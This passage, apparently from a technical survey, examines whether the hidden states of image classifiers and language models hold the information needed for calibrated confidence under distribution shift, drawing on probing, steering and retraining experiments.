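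Probes can also exploit clues that have little to do with uncertainty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that reasoning length, answer form and problem difficulty all predict correctness. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states read early in the reasoning added little across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which is better evidence of a signal about the particular answer. Clues such as length matter even more under shift. If long answers are usually wrong in the source and usually right in the target, a probe that relies on length will fail even if a real error signal hasn't changed.

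Another check is to train a probe to predict one model's errors from a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on a model's own representation of a question predicted its errors no better than probes on another model's. This is partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where the models disagreed, probes on a model's own states predicted its errors better for factual tasks, but not for mathematics.

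### Checks on the probe itself

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features. If a researcher has 1,800 labelled examples, a linear probe can almost always fit them perfectly, whatever the labels, because it has more weights than examples. Only the probe's score on new examples is therefore evidence that the layer holds the missing information. Shuffling the labels can help catch mistakes in the split between training and test examples. If each question gets one shuffled label for all its answers, a probe should score about 0.5 on the test examples. A higher score suggests that some questions are in both sets.

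The size of a probe affects what its success shows. A very large probe could learn to solve the task even from raw pixels, so its success would show only that the information was somewhere in the input. Success with a linear probe on the last hidden layer is more informative, because the network's own readout is also linear and could have used the same direction. If a linear probe fails and a larger one succeeds, the information is present but needs further processing before a linear readout can use it.

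Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that larger probes on Qwen3-8B added little when the features were already informative and usually transferred worse to other datasets. Linear probes needed only about 128 to 256 labelled examples to get close to their best performance, so training a target probe can require little labelling.

Researchers also have to test several layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on the plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. The probes may have been detecting whether the city and country match, which makes a plain statement true and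 a negated one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

For arithmetic, the truth of a statement became decodable only in later layers, so a test of one early layer would have missed it. But trying every layer and reporting the best test score makes a probe look better than it is. Researchers should choose the layer using data separate from the test data.

### Novel images

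Li, Lu and colleagues used a target probe to measure how much information about novelty the features of image classifiers hold. They took the final features of two ResNets and two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet. The novel images came from three other collections, including ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes absent from the training set. For each collection, they trained a linear classifier, called an oracle, on the features of familiar and novel images, then tested it on held-out images.

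An ordinary novelty detector has no novel images to learn from. A common one uses the Mahalanobis distance from an image's features $h$ to the nearest class:

$$d(h)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within classes. A large distance suggests a novel image. This detector is the equivalent of a source probe, because it uses only familiar images.

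The detector can fail because novel and familiar images have indistinguishable features, or because the features that distinguish them are lost among many irrelevant ones. To measure the second problem, Li, Lu and colleagues gave the detector some help. They used both familiar and novel images to find the main directions in which the features vary, and kept the number of directions that gave the best detection. If $A_\text{all}$ is the detector's AUROC with all the features, $A_\text{best}$ its AUROC with the selected ones, and $A_\text{oracle}$ the oracle's, the detector's error splits into three parts:

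$$1-A_\text{all}=\underbrace{(1-A_\text{oracle})}_{\text{indistinguishable}}+\underbrace{(A_\text{best}-A_\text{all})}_{\text{irrelevant}}+\underbrace{(A_\text{oracle}-A_\text{best})}_{\text{other}}$$

For example, if the AUROC is 0.75 with all features, 0.88 with the selected features and 0.92 for the oracle, the total error of 0.25 consists of 0.08 from indistinguishable features, 0.13 from irrelevant features and 0.04 from other causes.

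In the experiments, selecting features raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the Vision Transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But in the smaller transformer, the selection that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on the other two collections, which contain textures and photographs of plants and animals. The features held information about each kind of novelty, but someone without examples of that kind couldn't have known which features to use. Garov and Chaudhuri found the same obstacle in theory.

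Some information was missing from the features altogether. The largest model that Li, Lu and colleagues tested was ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a Vision Transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. Even in this model, indistinguishable features accounted for an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, meaning that the oracle ranked a familiar and a novel photograph the wrong way round more than one time in 20. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and a large gap between them remained as models grew.

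Li, Lu and colleagues argue that no detection method could remove the 5%. The experiment doesn't establish this, because their oracle was linear and used only the final features. A more flexible classifier or a probe of an earlier layer might separate some of the remaining images. The result shows that a linear readout of the final features couldn't have made all the distinctions, even with labelled examples of the novel classes.

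A small classifier can lose much more information. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, and a plot of the features showed dogs overlapping with cats. This may be feature collapse caused by the training labels.

### Probes of language models under shift

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict the quality of language models' answers. They kept each test set fixed and varied the probe's training data, from the same dataset as the test set to increasingly different ones. Each probe had 1,800 training examples, so differences in the amount of data can't explain the results.

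They scored the probes with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Like the risk-coverage curve in the satellite study, it depends on the order of the answers by confidence, but it tracks the average quality of those that remain as a user discards the least certain first. The area under this quality curve, $\text{AUC}_\text{unc}$, is larger if the bad answers go first. The PRR compares it with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

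$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_\text{unc}-\text{AUC}_\text{rnd}}{\text{AUC}_\text{oracle}-\text{AUC}_\text{rnd}}$$

A perfect order scores 1, a random order scores 0, and an order worse than random scores below 0. Suppose four answers, from most to least certain, are right, wrong, right and wrong. As the user discards the least certain answers first, the share of right answers among those left goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, an average of 0.67. The average is 0.79 for a perfect order and 0.50 for a random one, so the PRR is 0.57. The AUROC of the same order is 0.75. Unlike AUROC, the PRR works when answers can be partly right. Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, an automatic rating of how well an answer agrees with a reference answer.

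The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B on three question-answering datasets with short answers. The baseline is the probability the model gave to its whole answer. It needs no training, so it is the same in every row.

| Probe's training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Mixture of nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
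| One other question-answering dataset | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Three summarisation datasets | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One summarisation dataset | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The top row shows the target probe, and the other rows show source probes. The middle-layer probe lost about a quarter to three fifths of its score when trained on a different distribution, but it worked once retrained on the test distribution. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information is still present under shift, but its relation to the hidden states changes.

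The drop doesn't seem to come from a poor choice of probe or too little data. Quadrupling the training examples raised the middle-layer probe's scores only slightly on a smaller group of test sets, from 0.59 to 0.62 on familiar data and from 0.30 to 0.32 after training on a different task. The more complex probes differed little in robustness, though some linear probes did worse. Srey and colleagues found the same general pattern in a separate comparison of 19 kinds of features. Transfer was worst between different types of task, and raw hidden states lost much of their advantage over simpler features such as output probabilities.

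These experiments changed the probe's training data but not the language model's. The model received the same questions and gave the same answers in every row, so its calibration did not worsen from the first row to the last. The results are therefore evidence about whether error signals have the same form across tasks, but they don't test what happens to the signal on text unlike anything in the model's own training data.

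The probes also reveal little hidden information on short answers. Llama's target probe scored 0.63, only a little better than the sequence probability at 0.57. For Gemma-2-9B, the middle-layer probe scored 0.58, below the sequence probability at 0.64, and the best of the other probe designs reached only 0.66. A user with no labelled data from the new task would usually do better to rely on the sequence probability than on the probe.

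Long answers provide stronger evidence that the hidden layers hold the missing information. On medical questions and news summaries, sequence probability was useless for Llama, with a PRR of −0.01, while the middle-layer target probe reached 0.32. Source probes scored only 0.03 to 0.12.

However, the results on long answers depend heavily on the measure of quality. Stacey and colleagues also trained a probe on GPT-5's grades of answers to medical questions. The probe scored 0.69 against GPT-5's grades when trained on the same dataset and 0.31 to 0.46 when trained on other datasets. The probe trained on the same dataset scored −0.08 against AlignScore. The two measures evidently capture different qualities in long answers, so a failure to transfer may partly reflect differences in how each dataset defines "correct".

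### Truth directions across tasks

If every task used the same direction in feature space to separate right answers from wrong ones, one probe would work for all of them. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained a linear probe on each of seven datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They then compared the weights of each pair of probes using cosine similarity:

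$$\cos(w_a,w_b)=\frac{w_a\cdot w_b}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe directions for most pairs of datasets had a similarity below 0.5. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both general-knowledge datasets, had a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59.

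"Orthogonal" is a strong word for these results, because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional feature space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Low similarity between weights also doesn't prove that two probes detect different things. If two features nearly always have the same value, a probe that uses only the first and a probe that uses only the second have a cosine of zero but make nearly the same predictions.

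Azizian and colleagues' other experiments are more convincing because they measured performance directly. A probe trained on the other six datasets together did substantially worse than one trained on the target dataset. A probe that could use labelled target data only to combine the directions from the other six datasets also did substantially worse. If the target's direction were a mixture of the others, this restricted probe should have done about as well as an unrestricted one.

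*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only a few. Its version of cosine similarity, which accounts for how the features vary, predicted transfer between domains with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.35 for Azizian and colleagues' plain cosine similarity. The two studies used different datasets and models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that plain cosine similarity misses much of what two probes share.

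### Reports of good transfer

Some probes transfer well to new datasets, but good transfer in one model doesn't guarantee it in another. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes to detect unsupported statements and reported AUROCs of 0.837 to 0.943 on a different question-answering dataset, though transfer to dialogue and summaries was weaker. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe of a Llama model beat always guessing the more common label by 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and by 15.2 on others. Probes of Gemma and Qwen models, tested in the same way, did worse than that baseline on average when transferred.

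Researchers disagree mainly because they have tested different degrees of shift. Azizian and colleagues found good transfer among three sets of factual questions but poor transfer to biology and mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues found that directions from different knowledge benchmarks agreed with one another but were nearly orthogonal to the direction from TruthfulQA. Someone could reasonably report a general truth direction after testing only knowledge benchmarks, but not after including TruthfulQA.

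Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier work on probes and found that no two papers used the same combination of shifted datasets. Of these papers, 54% tested only one type of shift, and 46% lacked a strong training-free baseline. A single test can be misleading. For example, one method that combines a probe with the sequence probability scored 0.59 in Llama after training on a mixture of nine other datasets, slightly above the sequence probability alone. After training on one other question-answering dataset, it scored −0.14.

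Training on several datasets might help a probe find a direction that works for all of them. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), joint training on three datasets improved transfer by 23 to 42 points in a Qwen, a Mistral and a Llama model, but by at most 5.2 points in the older GPT-2 models. Azizian and colleagues found that mixing tasks didn't solve the transfer problem. Their mixtures ranged from trivia to arithmetic, while the improvements in *The Confidence Manifold* were on science and common-sense questions, which may explain part of the difference.

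Even a probe that scores well on average within one task may miss a particular type of error if the hidden states hold little accessible information about it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, and only indirectly whether its answer is true. Some wrong answers had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, so standard detectors missed them. These errors resemble the indistinguishable images in Li, Lu and colleagues' experiments.

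### Decodable information may go unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a layer has two features, and the network's readout gives a weight of 3 to the first and 0 to the second. If the second feature perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, a probe of this layer will have an AUROC of 1. Yet setting the second feature to zero for every input wouldn't change any of the network's answers or confidences.

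The probes in *Grounding Probes* illustrate this gap between decoding and use. They detected errors in one model's text from the hidden states of a second model that read it. The second model didn't write the text, so its hidden states can't have influenced the answer or the first model's confidence. A probe of the first model's own states could likewise be detecting properties of the text that don't affect its confidence. Testing whether they do requires intervening on the features, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their abstention experiments.

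## Testing the path from hidden layers to stated confidence

A network's features may contain information about likely errors, but later steps still have to turn those features into a confidence. In an image classifier, those steps are the last layer or last few layers. A language model has an output layer and may also have to put its confidence into words. To find where information is lost, researchers change one step, hold the others fixed, and measure how the confidence changes.

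### Retraining the classifier on frozen features

One test is to keep the features fixed and train a new final classifier on the same training images. If calibration improves, the original features and training data could have supported better-calibrated confidences, so at least part of the problem was in the original final classifier.

Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, ran this test on wide residual networks, which are ResNets with many features per layer. After ordinary training, they froze the feature layers, attached three new layers with random starting weights, and trained those with the same loss. On average, the new layers reached their best validation loss after little more than one pass through the training images. To test under shift, they used corrupted photographs and, for a network that reads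 house numbers, images rotated by up to 180 degrees. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

| Training data | Clean images, original | Clean images, retrained | Shifted images, original | Shifted images, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 20.3 | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 40.5 | 17.4 |
| House numbers | 3.5 | 0.4 | 47.1 | 31.0 |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. The extra layers don't explain the improvement, because a network that included them but was trained in a single stage had an ECE of 6.7 on CIFAR-10. Jordahn and Olmos suggest that joint training lowers the loss by moving the features of training images far from the class boundaries, which raises confidence, while a classifier trained on frozen features can't move them.

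The results may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Jordahn and Olmos trained one original network per dataset and reported the best of several sizes for the new layers. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.4 for the smallest of the six sizes and between 2.1 and 4.0 for the others. Their temperature-scaling baseline also looks weak. It lowered the ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images only to 15.2, while Guo and colleagues reached 1.3 on such images with a different network. A better-fitted temperature might have matched the retrained classifier.

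Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with four architectures in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, but it helped much less. On clean images, average ECE rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 4.0 to 4.3, and fell on CIFAR-100, from 15.0 to 12.4. The procedure possibly helped less because they retrained for 40 passes at a high learning rate, whereas Jordahn and Olmos used a low one and stopped early. A new classifier that trains for long enough on the same features may become overconfident again.

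Ni and colleagues' own method makes this harder. In each pass through the data, it switches off a random subset of the new classifier's weights and does not update them. Average ECE fell to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 on CIFAR-100. In a breakdown for one network on CIFAR-100, switching off weights lowered ECE only from 16.0 to 13.1. Also keeping those weights fixed lowered it to 2.9, and further adjustments lowered it to 1.7. Frozen features can therefore support good calibration on clean images, but the result depends heavily on the retraining method.

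Some of this improvement may come from correcting the overall level of confidence. The masking method is partly aimed at that level, since it adjusts the share of active weights using the gap between average confidence and a discounted version of training accuracy. Neither method did much to improve detection of images from unfamiliar datasets. With Jordahn and Olmos's retraining, the AUROC for this task fell from 0.891 to 0.874 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.945 to 0.935 on house numbers, but rose from 0.785 to 0.823 on CIFAR-100. With masking, it rose by less than 0.01 on both datasets tested. These figures only measure detection of unfamiliar images, and the ranking of right and wrong answers could have changed more.

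The retrained classifiers still had large errors on shifted images, but the features may not have lost the necessary information. The classifiers were trained only on clean images, so they may not have learned how to use it. A more informative test would keep the same features frozen and train a new classifier on labelled shifted images. If this improved the ranking of answers, and not only the errors that a temperature fitted on those images could correct, the features must have held information that the original readout didn't use.

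### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

In a language model, the last step before the softmax can change confidence without changing the answer. Each neuron in the final layer adds a vector to the model's hidden state $x$. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the hidden state's entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and an output matrix $W$ turns the result into one logit per token. Suppose a neuron adds a vector $w$ that the output matrix nearly ignores, so $Ww\approx 0$. For vectors whose entries already average zero, and leaving out the normalisation's learned scale and bias, the new logits are

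$$z'=\frac{W(x+w)}{\sigma'}\approx\frac{Wx}{\sigma'}=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,z$$

where $\sigma'$ is the new standard deviation. The neuron has made the hidden state larger, and normalisation has compensated by shrinking every logit by the same factor. This is temperature scaling with $T=\sigma'/\sigma$, except that the temperature can differ for every token the model predicts. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, for example, the effect is the same as a temperature of 2.

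*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons, in several model families with up to 7 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden state has 768 dimensions, and the output matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to almost zero. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions. Their weights are unusually large even though training penalises large weights, which suggests that these neurons help reduce the loss.

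To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with normalisation as usual and once with $\sigma$ held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, holding $\sigma$ fixed removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Measuring only what a neuron adds directly to the logits would have missed these neurons' main effect.

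One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 becomes very confident in the copy because it can look up what comes next. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first half, the entropy of the output fell by up to 70%, so the model would have been even more confident without that rise. Disabling the attention heads that detect repetition lowered the neuron's activation. Earlier parts of a network can therefore send a signal that adjusts its final confidence.

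Token-frequency neurons work differently. They shift each logit in proportion to how common the token is in general:

$$z_i'=z_i+c\,\bigl(\log f_i-\overline{\log f}\bigr)$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the training text, the bar denotes an average over all tokens, and $c$ depends on the neuron's activation. With $c=0.1$, if one token is 100 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 1.6. Unlike a change of temperature, this can change which token is most likely. In Pythia 410M, a model with public training text, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions tended to be closer to the overall token frequencies. One neuron moved the output towards those frequencies by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model already gave them too much probability.

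The hidden layers could contain a signal that an input is unfamiliar, but the signal wouldn't change the output's scale if it didn't reach these entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues studied ordinary web text and repeated text, so their results don't establish whether this happens under shift. The neurons also regulate confidence in the next token, which may differ from the chance that a whole answer is right.

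### Where verbal confidence comes from

Stating confidence in words adds another step where a language model can lose information. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied this step mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose a confidence category. The model might compute its confidence only when it responds to this request, or it might compute something like a confidence while processing the answer and retrieve it later.

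Two tokens in the prompt distinguish these possibilities: the newline just after the answer, and the final colon, after which the model gives its rating. Activations at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those at the newline can't depend on the request for a rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues intervened at both tokens in several ways:

- They added the difference between typical high-confidence and low-confidence activations. This changed the rating most in layers 21–25 at the newline and layers 30–35 at the colon.
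- They replaced the answer's tokens with average activations, which reduced ratings of high-confidence answers to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the newline alone, in a single layer, brought part of the confidence back.
- They moved the newline's activation from one question to another. Activations from low-confidence questions lowered the ratings of high-confidence ones, and the reverse swap raised them. Both changes went beyond those from swaps between questions with similar confidence.
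- They blocked attention between tokens. With a short prompt, cutting the colon off from the newline changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than in a control.

The results support the second possibility, that the model stores a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct link from newline to colon had no effect, probably because the signal could instead travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. The researchers found similar storage at the newline in a smaller Qwen model and in Magistral Small, which reasons at length before it answers.

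Activations at the newline accounted for 38% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, compared with 10% for a combination of six measures based on the answer's token probabilities. The ratings therefore contain more than a summary of those probabilities. But they were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

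In their abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues also probed activations at an earlier point, the last token before Gemma gives its answer. These activations predicted both verbal and output confidence, and the two predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27% of the variance in verbal confidence beyond what output confidence explained, and 45% of the variance in output confidence beyond what verbal confidence explained. Activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, barely predicted either measure. The confidence signal therefore depends on the options, though it only weakly indicates whether the answer is right.

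A probe can detect information about a rating in activations that play no part in producing it, so the probe results don't show that the model uses its pre-answer activations to produce a verbal rating. When Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues steered, restored or averaged out activations at the equivalent pre-answer token, the ratings didn't change, even though a probe could partly predict them from that token. Probes also detected information about correctness and confidence at the token just after the newline, where interventions had no effect either. The comparison isn't exact because the two sets of experiments used different question formats.

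### Whether confidence causes abstention

The abstention experiments provide causal evidence about behaviour, since Gemma abstained more often when steered towards low confidence and less often when steered towards high confidence. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the steering vector from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, so the vector couldn't simply encode the difference between right and wrong answers. For half of these questions, the model's probability for its answer was far above its probability for abstaining, and for the other half the two were close.

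Because of how the questions were chosen, the vector partly encodes how close the model is to abstaining. Adding it should therefore change abstention even if the model has no general sense of confidence, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. One analysis attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability between answering and abstaining, and 26% to a change in how confidence determines the choice. It has the same problem, because the probability of abstaining is part of the supposed cause and also largely determines the outcome.

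The researchers measured output and verbal confidence before the option to abstain was available, so neither measure can have included a probability of abstaining. Both still predicted abstention, which is better evidence that the signal is more general. In GPT-4o, the effect of output confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty or topic. GPT-4o also abstained more often when the researchers raised the confidence threshold below which it was told to abstain, though it was more cautious than instructed. At an output confidence of 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only about 46%. The link between confidence and abstention in these results is correlational.

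The confidence signal poorly predicted which of Gemma's answers were wrong. Gemma answered 33.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 93% under the strongest steering towards high confidence, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. This implies that about 51% of the additional answers were right.

### Stated confidence and the chance of being right

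Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, examined why a model's stated confidence differs from its actual success rate. They had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters solve each problem 50 times, and separately asked them how confident they were of solving it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on activations from before the model began solving predicted the success rate on maths problems with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe predicted stated confidence, but the cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04.

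Low cosine similarity alone is weak evidence that confidence and accuracy are represented separately, so Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, about the same as for random sets. The relationship also depended on the prompt. For directions calculated from average activations, the cosine similarity between confidence and accuracy reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response.

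They then used the accuracy probe to correct the model's stated confidence. For each problem, they took a target confidence from the probe and steered the model just enough to state roughly that number. ECE on maths problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge needed for calibrated confidence but fail to express it. The probe's success supports this for the maths problems, but the fall in ECE adds little further support, because printing the probe's estimate would also have given a calibrated number. The steering does show that a single direction can control the confidence a model states. A vector calculated from maths problems also worked on other datasets. On trivia questions, it moved Llama's average stated confidence from 6% to 77%, though it moved Qwen's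 only from 53% to 64%. But they measured the improvement in calibration only on maths, with a probe fitted to maths. To improve calibration under distribution shift, the accuracy probe would have to transfer as well, and such probes often don't.

### Inserting doubt into a model's reasoning

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, Theron (2026) tested whether models would correct their mistakes if their stated confidence fell. Four models solved maths problems in steps and reported their confidence after each one. Another model located the first mistake in each failed solution.

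The models' average stated confidence in the mistaken step was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Their confidence that the whole solution was still on track fell by at least 10 points at only 8.7% of Llama's mistakes and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' mistakes. Among steps at the same position in a solution, this confidence separated sound steps from those at or after a mistake with AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.56.

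Theron then cut solutions off just after a mistaken step, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. The two versions had the same format, so any difference in the results must come from the number. He did the same after correct steps to measure how often low stated confidence made the model abandon a sound solution. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

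| Model | After a mistake, 95% | After a mistake, 10% | After a correct step, 95% | After a correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

Every model corrected more mistakes after a low-confidence mark, although the mark didn't indicate what was wrong. Instructing the models to recheck their work whenever confidence was below 50% raised the correction rates after a 10% mark to 38.0% for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama, 9.4% for Mistral and 38.5% for Phi-4.

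Low-confidence marks are useful only if they appear mostly at real mistakes. For Llama, without the extra rule, a 10% mark gains 10.2 points after a mistake and costs 13.0 points after a correct step. If a fraction $\pi$ of marked steps are mistakes, the net effect is positive when

$$10.2\,\pi>13.0\,(1-\pi)$$

At least 56% of the marks must therefore be at mistakes. The equivalent minimum is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

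These models can correct mistakes to some extent once they have stated doubt, but they almost never state doubt after making a mistake. Theron's interventions change only the text, so they can't show whether the hidden layers fail to represent the mistake or the readout fails to pass that information on. Distinguishing the two would require probing activations at the mistaken step and then intervening on whatever the probe found.

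### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can change a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to the signal a researcher has in mind. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) provide an example in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*. They paired ambiguous sentences with unambiguous rewrites and calculated the average difference in activations between the two. Adding this ambiguity direction affected the model's judgements of ambiguity slightly more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. It improved calibration on question answering only sporadically.

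They had more success with fine-tuning that penalised changes in activations outside the ambiguity directions. They measured Llama-3.3-70B's calibration on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that can have several readings, using a smoothed version of ECE.

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering along ambiguity directions | 0.458 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 |
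| Fine-tuning restricted to random directions | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning restricted to ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone achieved over 90% of the improvement from 0.543 to 0.090 seen with the ambiguity directions, and random directions did nearly as well. The ambiguity directions seem to have contributed something, but Nikas and colleagues caution that these directions may not represent ambiguity itself. The researchers didn't compare them with directions for difficulty or other kinds of uncertainty.

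Other interventions need different controls. In the swap experiment, an activation from another question might disrupt the model regardless of confidence, so Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues compared it with swaps between questions of similar confidence. Theron's 95% marks serve the same purpose. In Phi-4, replacing the model's usual mark with 95% increased visible backtracking from 0.5% to 20.5% of continuations, so anyone comparing the 10% mark only with untouched text would have wrongly attributed all of the change to low confidence.

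Interventions can also produce activations that never occur naturally, and the model's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues checked that their interventions moved activations no further than the usual distance between two questions. This makes unnatural activations less likely but doesn't rule them out. Suppose two features always have the same value, either both 1 or both −1. The two natural states are about 2.8 units apart. Changing one feature's sign moves the activation only 2 units but produces a combination that never occurs naturally.

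Removing a signal can also give misleading results, depending on what one measures afterwards. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that erasing a few directions associated with correctness reduced a probe's performance to chance. The erasure method chooses directions to make the signal undetectable, so this mainly confirms that the method worked and doesn't establish that the model had been using those directions. The paper has stronger evidence that the model uses them, since steering along the correctness direction changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points.

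### Which experiments involved distribution shift

Few of these experiments measured confidence on shifted inputs.

| Experiment | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Retraining on frozen features | Clean images, corrupted photographs and rotated house numbers |
| Retraining with masked weights | Clean images and corrupted photographs |
| Entropy and token-frequency neurons | Web text and repeated text |
| Source of verbal confidence | Trivia, with repeats on maths and exam questions |
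| Steering of abstention | Factual multiple-choice questions |
| Matching stated confidence to a probe | Steering vector tested across datasets, calibration tested only on maths |
| Inserted confidence marks | Maths problems |
| Ambiguity directions | Directions calculated from sentences, then applied to questions |

Only the two image experiments compared calibration on familiar inputs with calibration on shifted ones. In the language-model experiments, some vectors worked on a new dataset, but nobody showed that the new questions were less familiar to the model or that its calibration was worse on them.

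A direct test would start with two sets of questions, one on which the model is well calibrated and another on which it is overconfident. Researchers could train a probe on labelled examples from the second set to find a direction in the activations that predicts errors. They could then change the activations along that direction and measure output and verbal confidence, using changes of the same size in random directions as a control. If confidence responded normally to these changes but was too high when the activations were left alone, the error signal would be too weak or its scale wrong. If the probe predicted errors well but changing the activations had no effect on confidence, the hidden layers would contain the information, but it would be lost before the output.

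## Varying the training data of image classifiers

Researchers have to train the same architecture again on different data to find out whether a network could have kept information that its features or output lack. Suppose two copies of a network learn to tell dogs from cats, using 1,000 photographs of each animal. The first copy trains on one breed of each animal, and the second on four breeds of each, with 250 photographs per breed. Both then classify breeds that neither copy trained on. If the second copy is less overconfident, the wider range of breeds in its training data is the likely cause, because the architecture, the loss and the number of images are the same. If it is just as overconfident, the cause may be the architecture, or four breeds may still be too few.

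Wider coverage can reduce miscalibration in two ways. For a network that is overconfident on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the rise in ECE from one to the other is roughly

$$\Delta_\text{cal}\approx\Delta_\text{acc}-\Delta_\text{conf}$$

where $\Delta_\text{acc}$ is the drop in accuracy and $\Delta_\text{conf}$ is the drop in confidence. The rise shrinks if accuracy holds up better or if confidence falls further. Only a larger fall in confidence, relative to the fall in accuracy, means that the network's confidence has become more responsive to unfamiliar inputs.

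### Unfamiliar varieties of familiar categories

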